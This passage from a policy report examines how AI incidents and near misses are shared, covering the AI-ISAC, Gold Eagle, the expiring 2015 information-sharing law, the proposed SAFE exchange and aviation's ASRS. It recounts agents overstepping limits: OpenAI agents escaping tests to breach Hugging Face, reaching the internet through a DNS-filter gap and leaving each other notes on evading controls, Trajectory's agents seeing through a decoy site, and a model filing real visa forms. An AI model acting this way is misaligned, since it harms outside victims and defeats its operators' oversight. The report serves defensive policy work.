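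Each alert also carries a rule on how widely recipients may share it. Many ISACs use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels. Red limits an alert to the people who received it. Amber lets them share it within their organisations and, in its looser form, with their clients. Green allows sharing within the wider security community, and clear allows publication.

The choice of label would matter a great deal in an AI centre, because the companies that build agents and those that use them belong to different industries. Suppose a developer warns that its model leaks files when it has access to email. If the warning is labelled red, a hospital that uses the model might never hear of the problem. A green label would probably allow the warning to reach the hospital, but an attacker might see it too.

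### Seventeen months of planning

The Action Plan gave the job of setting up the AI-ISAC to the Department of Homeland Security, together with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the centre would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. It would help AI companies exchange information about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses in every sector.

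The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, already had a simpler arrangement. In January 2025 it released a playbook (CISA, 2025) for the companies in its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The playbook explained how they could voluntarily share information about incidents and weaknesses in AI systems, which protections applied, and what the agency would do with it.

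The latest detailed official account of the AI-ISAC dates from 3 February 2026, when Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a draft memo was going through the government and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him as saying officials were still looking for "the right balance" between government and industry leadership. They also wanted to avoid duplicating what private companies already had. Andersen hoped that getting the design right would keep the industry from setting up a parallel group later.

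The members of the Frontier Model Forum had agreed on their confidential information exchange four months before the Action Plan, so in a sense an information-sharing centre for AI already existed. A private body also uses the name AI-ISAC, so "the AI-ISAC" does not always refer to the government's plan.

Deciding who should run the centre is hard because each option puts off some of the people it needs. Developers may withhold information if the government runs it, for fear that officials will use their reports against them. If developers run it, banks and hospitals may get no more from it than they do from the Forum.

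### Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws

The administration moved much faster on a narrower project. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. The White House launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the order also gave the National Cyber Director's office and the National Security Agency (NSA) a part in setting it up.

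Advanced models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Several companies may scan the same program and report the same flaw, and the program's authors may be volunteers with little time to sort through the reports. Companies in Gold Eagle coordinate their scans and submit what they find. The clearinghouse checks that each flaw is real and removes duplicates, and engineers from government and industry decide which to fix first. It then informs the software's maker through VINCE, a disclosure platform that CISA already used.

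Participation is voluntary. The White House would not identify the companies involved, but described them as open-source software partners and critical infrastructure companies (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). Reuters reports that they also include developers of open-source AI models.

Gold Eagle, which started the day after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, does not replace an AI-ISAC. It could have handled the previously unknown flaw in the package service that let the agents reach the internet during that breach, although OpenAI reported it directly to the vendor. But it has no obvious place for the more important warning, a report that agents were leaving each other notes on how to get around controls. Mondaq explains that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels.

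### IT-ISAC's case against a new centre

The information technology industry's long-standing ISAC, IT-ISAC, thinks a new one for AI is unnecessary. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created an ISAC for phishing or custom malware. An existing ISAC looks at all the threats its members face and can tell them which to deal with first, while a centre for a single technology would see only some of those threats.

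IT-ISAC also points out that the government could already share what it knows about AI threats. ISACs have procedures for exchanging sensitive information with officials, and a national council connects the industries. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre might compete with it for members and attention. But its practical point is a good one, because a hospital that already reads alerts from its own industry's ISAC is more likely to act on a warning from there than to join another organisation.

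IT-ISAC's argument is weaker for agents that fail without an attacker. IT-ISAC published it in 2025, before the main breakouts became public, and described AI as a tool that criminals and spies use. Nobody directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Understanding that attack required the developer's transcripts and people who could interpret them. A hospital or water ISAC has little reason to employ such people.

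The two designs are compatible. A small AI centre could collect reports from developers, testing companies and software registries, and have specialists work out which models and tools a problem affects. The existing ISACs could then send these findings to their members in a form that suits each industry. This would address Andersen's concern about duplication.

### The June dispute over Mythos and Fable

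An ISAC mostly handles information that companies are free to discuss. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that the most serious misuse of AI needs a different kind of channel, because part of the evidence is classified. Hersman formerly directed the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Her main example is a dispute between the government and Anthropic.

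In the spring of 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 was too good at hacking for a general release. It gave selected defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing. Anthropic also released Fable 5, a version of the model with safeguards. On 12 June the government used export controls to force the company to take down both models. Anthropic disputed the decision, and the two sides reached an agreement that restored access on 30 June.

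The government had reason to be cautious. According to Reuters, US officials feared that attackers could use such models against banks, hospitals and energy networks, and Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to restrict Mythos. Fable's safety depended on its safeguards. If someone had found a way past them, officials could not have known at first how much of Mythos's ability the method exposed or how quickly it would spread.

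Anthropic replied that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, not a universal one. A universal jailbreak works on almost any request, so it removes most of a model's protection at once. A narrow one works only in certain cases, and a developer can often block it without withdrawing the model. A takedown also harms security because defenders lose access to the model too.

Much of this disagreement was about facts that both sides could have checked together, such as which requests the jailbreak worked on and whether the answers gave an attacker anything new. Hersman writes that the two sides had no shared factual basis and no standard process, so they made up the rules as they went along. She says the government's conduct seemed punitive and arbitrary, and thinks it damaged trust on both sides.

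An agreed channel might have established the facts in days, but officials and companies would still have had to settle who decides when a model is too dangerous to stay available, and how much risk is acceptable. The dispute could also cause such a channel to fail, because a company that expects officials to respond to a jailbreak by shutting down its product has a good reason not to report the next one. Officials would need to tell companies in advance what kind of finding could lead to a takedown, and give them a chance to fix lesser problems first.

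The June executive order may help with timing. Gold reports that it requires a system for companies to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The government and the company could then argue about a safeguard before customers depended on the model. The government had not publicly set up this system when Gold Eagle launched.

### A fusion centre for classified intelligence

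Hersman expects the next such dispute to be about biology. She cites a 2025 knowledge test on which AI models outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, but notes that knowing about viruses is not the same as building a weapon. Because cyberattacks are common, defenders know roughly what to expect and have places to share information. Biological attacks are rare, and government and industry have no established channel for discussing them. Much of what the government knows about the people who might attempt one is secret.

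A developer may notice a customer asking worrying questions about a pathogen without knowing whether the customer is a student or belongs to a group that intelligence agencies are watching. The agencies may know about the group but not that it is using the model. A fusion centre would combine classified intelligence with developers' data so that analysts could link the customer to the group. Hersman notes that several research organisations have made related proposals, including one from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy for a single federal "fusion point" for information about AI risk.

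Such a centre would have serious drawbacks. Developers' staff would need security clearances, and intelligence agencies might gain access to the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Most firms that use agents could not receive its findings unless someone wrote an unclassified version. The centre would suit a few very dangerous cases, but it would be a poor way to tell thousands of businesses about a faulty update.

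### A law that keeps expiring

Companies that share security information with the US government or with each other rely on the legal protections of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which has the same initials as the agency CISA. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) lists these protections. Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from certain lawsuits over monitoring their systems and sharing what they find, and from antitrust claims. The information they share is exempt from public records requests and keeps any status it had as a trade secret or privileged legal material. Federal agencies may use it only for cybersecurity purposes.

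Congress gave the Act a life of ten years and has since renewed it for months at a time.

| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during the government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | Extended |
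| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | Extended by a law of 2 September |

The February 2026 renewal was retroactive to the original expiry, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). A company that kept sharing during the lapses therefore got its protection back, but its lawyers could not have counted on that when deciding whether to send a warning.

Gold Eagle also depends on the Act. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) quotes a letter in which industry associations say that the clearinghouse is "fundamentally at risk" without it. The associations want a permanent solution, so they have a reason to describe the danger in strong terms. Still, a company would struggle to plan a lasting exchange around a law that might end within ten weeks.

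A long renewal has support in both parties. The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035, and 35 business associations urged Congress on 1 November to keep that provision, as MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports. The Senate had not begun debating its own version, because a vote to start debate failed in July over unrelated matters. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has also held up a long renewal because he wants it to address free speech. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) still gave the Act's expiry date as 11 December.

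The Act covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". Its definition of an indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, so the technique an agent used to escape from a test would probably qualify. An account of the training that made the agent try to escape, or a report that an agent lied to a person, fits the definition less well. Before sharing anything, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat, which would be slow with thousands of pages of transcripts.

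### From CIPAC to ANCHOR-CI

Protection from lawsuits is of limited use if companies have nowhere to talk. From 2006, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in private, because Homeland Security had exempted it from the federal law that opens advisory meetings to the public. The department ended CIPAC in March 2025, and its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed about 16 months later. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes the framework's four types of council, in which companies advise the department and exchange information with it.

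CISA wanted the new framework to include infrastructure operators that had no clear place in the old one, and to allow working groups on particular topics. AI agents would be an obvious topic. But Homeland Security created ANCHOR-CI under a power that covers advisory committees and gives companies no immunity from lawsuits. Companies still depend on the 2015 Act for that immunity, so if the Act lapsed, they could still meet but would have much less protection for what they say. ANCHOR-CI's first term is also only two years, though the secretary can extend it.

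### Channels that emptied or moved

Even a channel with a legal basis can fall out of use. Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free CISA service that lets computers exchange indicators without a person reading them first. Homeland Security's inspector general found in a 2024 audit that the number of indicators shared through AIS fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022. A major federal contributor had stopped sending them because of security concerns, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

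These figures are several years old and don't show how much AIS carries today, but they do show how heavily an exchange can depend on one large contributor. An AI centre would face the same risk, since a handful of developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. The House's defence bill would require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time, which AIS was meant to provide, but it cannot oblige companies to send any.

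Sharing that is less automated has a better record. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on this kind of sharing, credits the 2015 Act with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into US telecommunications networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the intruders and passed information to 80 other countries. Nobody can show how much they would have shared without the Act, but the case suggests that sharing works better when the participants have a specific attack to stop.

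CISA's position has become less certain. In early 2026 it was trying to rebuild its depleted staff. The White House later set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, with subcommittees on infrastructure operators, incident reporting and law enforcement. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reports that public discussion of the task force has left out CISA, and that experts think the task force could therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators. These operators already know CISA's staff and procedures. If the task force sets up a new channel, they will have to learn whom to tell and whether the old protections still apply.

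### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the standards institute NIST published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The document calls these systems "super intelligence" (SI) because a recent executive order told agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has likewise been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

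According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the document counts uninstructed actions by agents as a control incident only if they are significant and compromise a policy, control or security measure that the operator imposed to limit the task or keep people in charge. An agent can cause a control incident without hacking, for example by making an unauthorised payment, contacting an outsider without permission or moving physical equipment. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

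Prompt injection falls outside the definition, because the agent is following an attacker's instructions. The exclusion separates two problems that need different fixes, but it can be hard to apply on the first day of an incident. Someone who sees an agent sending files to a stranger may not know whether it read a hidden instruction or acted on its own. Operators would do well to preserve the same evidence in both cases and classify the incident later.

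Under the practices, operators should keep the model's weights and intermediate versions, the test environment, and time-stamped logs that agents cannot alter. The logs should let an investigator reconstruct what the agent did, which tools it called and how it reasoned. Operators should also record actions that the system rejected, since a blocked attempt may be the first sign of trouble.

Several of the practices would have helped in the cases of July 2026.

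| Practice | Where it would have applied |
|---|---|
| Have people, and models from a different family, check the key facts | The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach relied on an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts |
| Look for similar behaviour in similar agents | OpenAI resumed testing two days after the July outage, and agents built a new message board |
| Notify third parties that were not the final target | The agents launched part of the attack from an application run by a customer of Modal |
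| Share lessons with testing companies and other suppliers | Irregular ran tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google |

The document recommends that operators tell anyone whose systems an agent compromised, and give their security teams timelines and transcripts. After meeting any legal reporting duties, operators should voluntarily report control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA, explaining the agent's unsanctioned actions as well as the damage to a system. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should also give the public details, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". OpenAI could have argued that it met this standard in the Medicare case, where it wanted to finish its investigation first. A deadline set in days would leave less room for that argument.

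An executive of Mitiga complains in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents* that the NIST document neglects victims. He counts about 30 disclosed accounts of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October, and says that in about half of them the agent reached an outside party. None of those outside organisations was training or testing such an agent, so none belonged to the document's main audience. Mitiga sells security services to organisations like these. The document does ask developers to notify victims and share evidence with them, so the complaint is overstated. But he is right that victims need their own advice, for example on keeping access logs long enough to investigate a breach they hear about 84 days later.

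MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plan to revise its general guide to incident response, possibly with a separate part for malfunctions and other unintended actions. NIST will also examine what information about AI incidents people need to share and how they should report it.

Under the October practices, developers are supposed to share more than the 2015 Act clearly protects. They are supposed to explain why an agent misbehaved, but that explanation may not count as a cyber threat indicator. They are also supposed to send it to CAISSI and the NSA, but the Act generally protects them from lawsuits over sharing with the government only when the information goes through Homeland Security. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a developer to report the flaw its agent exploited but not why the agent misbehaved. The House bill would add a definition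 of AI to the Act, but to close this gap Congress would also have to protect reports about an agent's behaviour and name the offices that may receive them.

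## Collecting near misses: the SAFE proposal and aviation's example

On 4 August 2026, a group of technology companies in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), two months before US agencies asked agent operators to report near misses voluntarily. The private exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses and turn recurring failures into advice for everyone. As of December 2026, SAFE still appears to be a draft.

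Nvidia, the chip maker, launched the alliance on 27 July, two weeks after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. It had more than 120 member organisations by the time the draft came out. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Hugging Face, a recent victim, among the contributors, along with Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Red Hat. InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026) also lists Capital One, Uber and Visa as members. Such companies are more likely to use frontier models than to build them, and the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is not open to them.

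Most of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had not joined the alliance by October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). The alliance promotes open models, and The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* reports that Dario Amodei kept Anthropic out because he feared people would turn open-weight models into weapons. On 2 September, the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. The move may reassure companies that didn't want to report their failures to a group run by Nvidia, but it doesn't address Amodei's concern about open models.

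### From a confidential report to published advice

Under the draft, a member would report any case in which an AI system gets into someone else's system without authorisation or breaches confidential information. It would also report an agent that keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects the probing is unauthorised. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) adds that members would report "certain near misses" and quotes the draft's rule that "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable". Anthropic first said that its July incidents happened because Claude believed its targets were simulated. Under SAFE, Anthropic would still have to report the incidents, and would list that belief as a possible cause.

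The rule on probing is weaker because it depends on what the operator suspects. An operator that hardly monitors its agents will suspect little and have little to report.

| Step | Time allowed in the draft |
|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible, with 72 hours to tell customers of a credible data exposure |
| Send SAFE an initial confidential report | Four business days |
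| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days, where security, the law and the investigation allow |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Channel Dive reports the 72-hour limit, and Axios reports the 90-day one. The order makes sense because victims hear first and the explanation can follow. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to send SAFE a first report within days of discovering the breach, instead of waiting a month to tell anyone outside the company.

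SAFE's analysts would then look for failures that recur in different organisations. According to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026), they would ask, among other things, whether a supplier of cloud services, tests, data or tools had undermined a control the company was relying on. In July, asking this would have led them to Irregular's test environment as soon as one developer reported an escape from it.

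The results could be reusable tests, detection rules, or policies that software can read and enforce. For agents that reach real systems by accident, the draft suggests blocking all outgoing traffic by default, listing the permitted targets, independently checking the isolation, and automatically stopping an agent when it is unclear which systems it may access. A list of permitted targets would have kept Irregular's agents away from the real web domain that shared a name with an invented company.

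The Linux Foundation promises that no single company or industry would control the findings. Government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers", which may make companies more willing to report. This limit also means that no one in SAFE could require a member to follow its advice.

### What failed attempts reveal

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, he points out that nobody publishes a report when an agent probes a boundary and fails. A failed attempt leaves no victim to complain and no stolen password to replace. The target may see one more failed login among thousands, and the operator may never open the log.

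Separate companies can each overlook a pattern that they would recognise if they pooled their reports. As an invented example, suppose that agents built on a certain model sometimes try to get out of their test environment, and that 2 per cent of attempts succeed. On average, 49 attempts will fail before the first success. If ten companies see five attempts each, any one of them has about a 90 per cent chance (0.98 to the fifth power) of seeing only failures, and five failures are easy to dismiss. Together the companies have 50 attempts, which is enough to show that the model does this regularly and which controls it tries to get past first.

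Sometimes the target does notice, as Epoch AI did when Trajectory Labs' agents probed its website in October 2026. Trajectory had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, so they searched the live site for answers that didn't exist. When Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's address and went back, twice. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts this and notes that Trajectory also disclosed a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave. The failed redirection is especially useful to other testers because it shows that they need to block access to the original site even if they provide a convincing copy. Epoch proposed that testing companies obtain consent beforehand, monitor the test and report fully afterwards.

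Neely thinks Trajectory and Epoch were open because each knew the other would publish. That is plausible, but this pressure is absent when the target has noticed nothing, because only the operator knows what happened and can choose whether to disclose it.

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed such a case in October. A model it was testing was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

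The damage was trivial, but the incident matters because an agent that replaces a missing simulation with the real thing could do the same with a payment system. SAFE's main triggers might not cover the case, since submitting a public form isn't really a break-in. Whether members would have to report it depends on which near misses the final version includes.

### How aviation separated reporting from punishment

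The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as a model. The United States created ASRS after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly and descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

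After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) changed its rules so that pilots cleared for an approach must stay at their last assigned altitude until they reach a published part of the route. United's near miss had already shown the need for this rule, and the FAA could have made the change before 92 people died.

The FAA set up a programme in 1975 for pilots to report their mistakes, but it was also the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it therefore handed the collection of reports to NASA, which knows aviation but has no power to punish pilots. The FAA still pays for the system. NASA has since received more than two million reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

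Each report arrives with a strip containing the reporter's name and contact details, so an analyst can phone with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing, keeping no record of the name. The analysts also remove the airline's name and replace the exact date and time with the month and part of the day. NASA sends alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA or whoever else can fix them, but it cannot order anyone to do so. Most of what NASA publishes appears later, in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter.

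Reporters have two kinds of protection. Section 91.25 of the federal aviation regulations forbids the FAA to use a report, or anything derived from it, to punish someone. But the FAA may learn of the same mistake from radar or a controller, and here a second protection applies. Under its Advisory Circular 00-46, it will still find that the pilot broke a rule, but will impose neither a fine nor a suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

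- The pilot broke the rule by accident and not deliberately.
- The event was not a crime or an accident, and did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it.

The programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still attached. The promise also binds only the FAA, so a passenger can still sue. Pilots therefore get a limited safe harbour that makes an honest mistake worth reporting but doesn't protect anyone who was reckless.

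### Testing the comparison

Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and describes the design of such systems along seven dimensions. These dimensions make it easier to see how much of aviation's model SAFE adopts.

| Dimension | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SAFE draft |
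|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learn from mistakes and hazards | Learn from failures and develop shared controls |
| Who reports, and to whom | Individuals, to a research agency | Mostly organisations, to an exchange that no single vendor controls |
| Type of incident | Unsafe events and conditions in flight operations | Security failures involving AI agents |
| How far the risk materialised | Hazards and near misses, but not accidents | Actual breaches and certain near misses |
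| Enforcement | Voluntary | Voluntary to join, after which members agree to report |
| Anonymity | NASA removes names and airlines | Confidential at first, then usually a public report |
| Action afterwards | Alerts, a newsletter and a database | Notices to victims, controls and updates on repairs |

The two systems have the same goal, and SAFE's backers are right that both industries need such a system. Much of what an AI company learns from its failures stays inside that company, as United's warning about Dulles stayed inside United.

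SAFE and NASA's system differ most in how they treat serious events. SAFE would collect reports of actual breaches, whereas in aviation, accident investigators handle the equivalent events. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that he thinks of the harness, which can record everything an agent does, as the flight recorder. The analogy is good, but flight recorders are used mainly in accident investigations, where the National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence and publishes its findings. NASA's system relies mostly on what people choose to report. SAFE would combine the two approaches, asking companies for the most damaging evidence while offering them less protection than a pilot gets for admitting to flying at the wrong altitude.

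### Companies hold the logs

A pilot can file a report without asking the airline, but an engineer who notices a near miss in an agent's log usually can't send that log to anyone, because it belongs to the company and may contain customers' data. Managers and lawyers decide whether to share it, and they think about lawsuits and share prices.

Another American programme, Flight Operational Quality Assurance, is closer to this situation because the company holds the evidence, as with agents. Airlines routinely analyse the data their aircraft record to look for events such as landing too fast. The FAA promises not to use data from an approved programme for enforcement, except in cases of crime or deliberate acts. Airlines can also pool this data, without names, to find out whether others have the same trouble at the same airport. SAFE's designers could learn at least as much from this programme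 as from the one they cite.

Outside researchers are the closest equivalent to pilots. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that independent testers of AI models lack legal protection. Many don't report the flaws they find, and others tell only one developer when several have the same problem. The paper offers legal wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith research, and proposes a centre to pass each report to everyone it affects. SAFE could pass on the reports, since its draft includes independent researchers among the members, but each developer would still have to promise not to sue.

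### Safe harbour for an AI developer

SAFE has no formal safe harbour. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been very little pushback and that people wanted to share. Security teams do often exchange warnings, but Soriano was speaking for the company that launched the alliance, and the developers with the most embarrassing logs had not joined.

The exchange could not protect its members much by itself. They can promise not to use one another's reports in court or in advertising, but they cannot bind a regulator or a customer whose data an agent has leaked. A judge might also order the exchange to hand over its files. The closest equivalent to the FAA's promise would be a law that bars authorities from using a report as evidence but lets them investigate the event by other means. Under such a law, California's attorney general could still have opened his investigation of the Hugging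 Face breach, but he would have had to build his case without OpenAI's report.

A reduced penalty would be harder to design. The FAA asks whether the pilot broke the rule deliberately, which works badly for agents because several parties may have had intentions. In an ordinary misuse case, only the attacker acts deliberately, so the developer should be able to report without fear, even though the event is a crime. If SAFE copied NASA's rule that crimes fall outside the programme, it would exclude these cases. When an agent misbehaves by itself, leniency should depend on what the company knew. A company that carried on despite earlier warnings would have a weaker claim than one that was surprised.

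Any safe harbour should also depend on warning the victims. A pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually has nobody to notify, but a developer whose agent has broken into a hospital's systems does. If a confidential report were enough to earn protection, a company could file one without telling the hospital.

CAISSI, the renamed AI centre within the standards institute NIST, could play NASA's part. It already receives voluntary reports under the October practices and doesn't enforce rules against developers. The White House has taken a different approach so far. Its task force said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and Hoefer reports that it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the process. If companies expect their reports to reach the people who can withdraw a model from the market, as the government did with Mythos and Fable,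 they will write them guardedly, as pilots would have done if they had reported to the FAA.

### Anonymity among a handful of developers

With tens of thousands of flights a day, an anonymous report that a crew misread an altitude on the way into Chicago could come from almost anyone. But a report that more than a thousand agents used an internal package service as a message board would have identified OpenAI to any rival that had heard of the breach, even with the company's name removed.

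NASA can remove the airline's name from a report and keep the type of aircraft, because the airline is usually not the manufacturer. Readers still learn that a certain switch in a certain cockpit is confusing. This method would suit companies that only use agents. A bank could report that a named model had leaked files through its email tool, and the published report could leave out the bank's name. But when a developer reports on its own model, the model's name identifies the developer. SAFE would then have to choose between hiding the developer's identity and telling customers which model failed, which is what they most need to know.

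The exchange could avoid this problem for near misses by publishing the control that failed instead of the event. For example, "Agents in separate test runs can communicate through a shared package service" is a useful warning that doesn't name a model. The exchange could hold the warning back until two or three companies had reported something similar, though other companies would then get it later. This is hardly a problem for breaches, because under the draft the member is expected to publish a factual report within 30 days anyway.

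Aviation also has more time to learn from each report. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a report about a badly placed switch may still be useful years later. OpenAI cut off access within weeks to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Findings about that model remain useful only where later models share the same traits, and SAFE's analysts would have to test whether they do.

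### What the number of reports can show

NASA warns users of its database that voluntary reports are not a representative sample. If the database holds a hundred reports of different flights that missed an assigned altitude, at least a hundred flights did so, but the true number could be slightly or vastly higher. Immunity also affects which mistakes people report. A pilot who knows that a controller saw the error has a much stronger reason to file within ten days than one whose error went unnoticed, so visible mistakes are likely to be overrepresented.

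SAFE's figures would have the same weakness, and even the minimum would be uncertain because one attack could be counted more than once. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had each reported the July attack before comparing their evidence, the exchange would have recorded two incidents, and perhaps a third if the cloud company Modal had reported its customer's compromised application.

Growth in membership would also distort the trend. Suppose SAFE received 20 reports from 100 members in its first year and 60 from 400 in its second. The total would have tripled, but reports per member would have fallen from 0.2 to 0.15. Neither figure would show whether agents had become safer, because members might also have run far more agents or started to look more carefully for near misses.

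Airlines can do better with recorded flight data because it also covers uneventful flights. An airline can work out how many landings in every thousand were too fast and compare this year with last. Companies that keep their agents' logs could give SAFE similar rates for how often agents try to get past a control.

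## Whether shared signals lead to action fast enough

An exchange like SAFE can set deadlines for its members' reports, but a report protects nobody until someone changes a safeguard or a rule. First, someone has to detect what an agent did, work out why, and notify the people who need to know. Other companies then have to act on the warning. The 2026 cases show how long most of these steps took.

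| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 15 minutes, after an OpenAI agent reached the internet on 20 September | About seven months, for Claude's break-in in January |
| Diagnosis | One day, for OpenAI to trace an internal alert to Hugging Face | 87 days, for Anthropic's review of its model's conduct in AISI's test |
| Notice to the victim | The same day, for Hugging Face | 30 days, for the Australian government |
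| Uptake by others | Two days, for Anthropic to start searching after OpenAI's disclosure | Unknown, because companies don't announce which warnings they ignored |
| Change of safeguard | About two and a half hours, to stop the training run of 20 September | More than two months after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents could still get onto the internet |
| Change of rule | 12 days, for OpenAI's disclosure framework | Nine months, from the signing of New York's law to its start |

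The September escape has the most precise timings. During training, the agent had to find information about a person from clues in a blog post. Its search tool returned nothing useful, so it tried to query other search engines directly. When that failed, it reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that translates web names into network addresses. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this about 15 minutes later and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after that. The run still went on for about two and a half hours because the "kill switch failed" (TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026) and staff had to stop it by hand, so a faster alert would have saved at most about 15 minutes.

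OpenAI then found earlier escapes by the same route, some of which its monitoring had rated as less serious than they were. In some cases, the company had assumed an agent never got out because the agent hadn't obtained the information it was looking for, even though its requests had reached outside services.

Detection took much longer in the Medicare case. According to Mediafax, OpenAI found the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It was reviewing its models' past activity at the time and expects the review to take months. It has already notified dozens of outside organisations. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the September incidents, Parekh (2026) reports that Sam Altman admitted the work was going more slowly than OpenAI would have liked. OpenAI has tens of thousands of episodes to examine, so the time needed to diagnose them may now delay more warnings than any reluctance to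 send warnings does.

### How fast agents' abilities grow

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an AI system can manage. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) define it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's success rate against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning that it completed about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself can work.

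At that time, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recent estimates, including the one in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), put the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/4) in t months.

| Delay | Length | Growth of the horizon meanwhile |
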